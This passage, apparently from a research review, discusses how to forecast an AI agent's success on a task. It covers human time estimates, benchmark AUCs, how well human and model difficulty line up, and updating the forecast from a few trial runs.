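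These AUCs aren't directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues'. An agent's average success rate can reach an AUC of 0.72 here only because the comparison mixes strong and weak agents. For a single agent, that predictor would have an AUC of 0.5.

When Ge and colleagues held out a whole benchmark, the best AUC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for the model's average success rate. The best scores are useful for a rough first guess but well below the upper limit of 0.91.

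Their main comparisons don't include a predictor that uses only human time. SWE-bench Verified already has annotators' time estimates, so researchers could add that comparison without timing anyone. It would show whether we learn more from reading a task than from knowing roughly how long it takes a person.

### Who can estimate the time?

A time-based forecast needs an estimate of human time, and even specialists make large errors on short tasks. On SWE-bench Verified's easiest tasks, the annotators' estimates convert to 3.9 minutes, but Kwa and colleagues measured an average of 33 minutes. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the curve gives a 91% chance of success at 3.9 minutes and 63% at 33 minutes. A user who knows the project could make a similar mistake by forgetting how much longer a newcomer needs.

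Language models could make the estimates instead. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 task descriptions, along with example tasks to show the expected range of difficulty, and asked how many minutes an expert would need. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' estimates bunched together and didn't separate the longer tasks well.

Bunching makes forecasts too cautious, meaning too close to 50%. If a model estimates 30 minutes for a 15-minute task and 2 hours for a 4-hour one, the same one-hour agent's forecast chances of success are 65% and 35%, instead of 77% and 23%. A user with a few timed tasks could correct this by spreading the estimates further apart, but only if the model ranks the tasks correctly by length.

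On Cybench, the two models put the tasks in roughly the right order, but their time estimates were consistently longer than the recorded times. The recorded times come from the fastest competing team, so the models' estimates may be closer to what an ordinary professional would need.

Liu and colleagues' own method, which estimates human time from AI results, did better on both benchmarks. Its estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded time for 92% of the Cybench tasks they analysed. But it requires models' results on the task being estimated, so it can't help a user decide whether to try a new task.

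Asking an agent how long it will take isn't a substitute. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested models from four families on 68 tasks and found that they overestimated their own running time by a factor of 4 to 7, often predicting minutes for tasks that took them seconds. These estimates may partly reflect how long a person would take, but the study compared them with the models' running times. When the harder-sounding task in a pair was the quicker one, GPT-5 chose the right order only 18% of the time.

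### Do models fail where people struggle?

People may judge a task by how hard it looks instead of how long it would take. This works only if models tend to fail at tasks people find hard. Zhou and colleagues were partly responding to the well-known exception that language models could solve very difficult university mathematics problems and still get some basic arithmetic wrong.

Human and model difficulty still match only moderately for newer reasoning models. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, with official error rates from hundreds of thousands of candidates. These error rates explained 27% of the variation between problems in average model accuracy when the models had little or no room to reason, and 18% when they reasoned at length. At 18%, knowing a problem's human error rate reduces the typical error in predicting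 the models' average score by less than a tenth.

The match is weak partly because the best models rarely fail. Gemini 3 Pro answered 99.4% of the problems correctly at its high reasoning setting, which leaves only about two failures. But Park and colleagues also found pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy and opposite patterns of failure. One model mostly missed problems that people found hard, while another solved the hardest problems and missed easier ones. A user who trusts a model with problems that look easy would run into more errors with the second model.

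The match was closer on questions about choosing the best explanation for a set of facts. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* compared people with several reasoning models on 160 questions. After controlling for question length, the share of models that answered a question correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. People were right 83% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 48% on those it got wrong.

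Logic exams gave a more mixed result. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models were right 86% of the time on problems that only 18% of people solved. But they did badly at some moderate levels of difficulty, with 0% accuracy where 31% of people succeeded and 29% where 46% did. The paper describes these as brittle spots, but neither low score differed significantly from the human rate, so the models' success on very hard problems is better established than their failures on moderate ones.

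These studies compare models' errors with people's errors, mostly without timing anyone. They also don't measure what users expect of a model, and a user may have learned that a particular model handles long calculations well but misreads diagrams. Asking people to predict a model's result before they see it, and recording how hard they found the problem, would separate their expectations of the model from their own difficulty with the problem.

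Other models' failures may predict a model's failure better than human difficulty does. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) studied judgements about physical events in videos and found a correlation of only 0.38 between a clip's difficulty for people and its difficulty for models. The models' errors overlapped much more with each other than with people's errors. The study included video models that work very differently from reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about how reasoning models perform on long tasks.

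Ge and colleagues found the same kind of agreement among coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of other agents that had solved a task predicted whether a new agent would solve it with an AUC of 0.85, and accounting for the new agent's likely ability raised the AUC to 0.93. A user with a new task has no results from other agents, but could run a cheaper model first and treat its failure as a warning.

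### A few trial runs

The user can also try the agent on similar tasks. Ge and colleagues measured how quickly trials reveal an agent's overall ability, using 30 combinations of model and agent software on SWE-bench Verified. Before any trials, they estimated each combination's ability from how its model and its software had done in other combinations. Without this estimate, it took trials on about 10 randomly chosen tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, the estimate no longer helped much.

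The average error in those first estimates was 0.79 in log-odds. An error of that size turns a true chance of 50% into a forecast of 31% or 69%. More trials on random tasks reduce this error, but they only show how good the agent is overall, not whether it can do the user's particular task.

Trials on closely related tasks can do both. If the agent's success rate on a group of similar tasks is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%, then after k successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next task is

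$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Three successes in three trials raise the forecast from 50% to 80%, and three failures lower it to 20%. A forecast based on human time would move that far only if the task took a person about a fifth as long, or five times as long.

How well an agent's results on some tasks predict its result on another depends on how similar the tasks are. Researchers could use METR's task families to compare this method with human time. For one task in each family, they could predict the agent's result first from the task's human time and then from the agent's results on two or three related tasks, and compare the AUCs.

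When a user can easily check the result, the simplest option is to let the agent try the task. If the work would take two hours by hand and checking takes ten minutes, an attempt saves time on average if the chance of success is above about 8%. This assumes that the user can recognise a failure, that a failed attempt does no damage and that running the agent costs little. Every forecast for the example two-hour task is above that threshold except the one for visual computer use.
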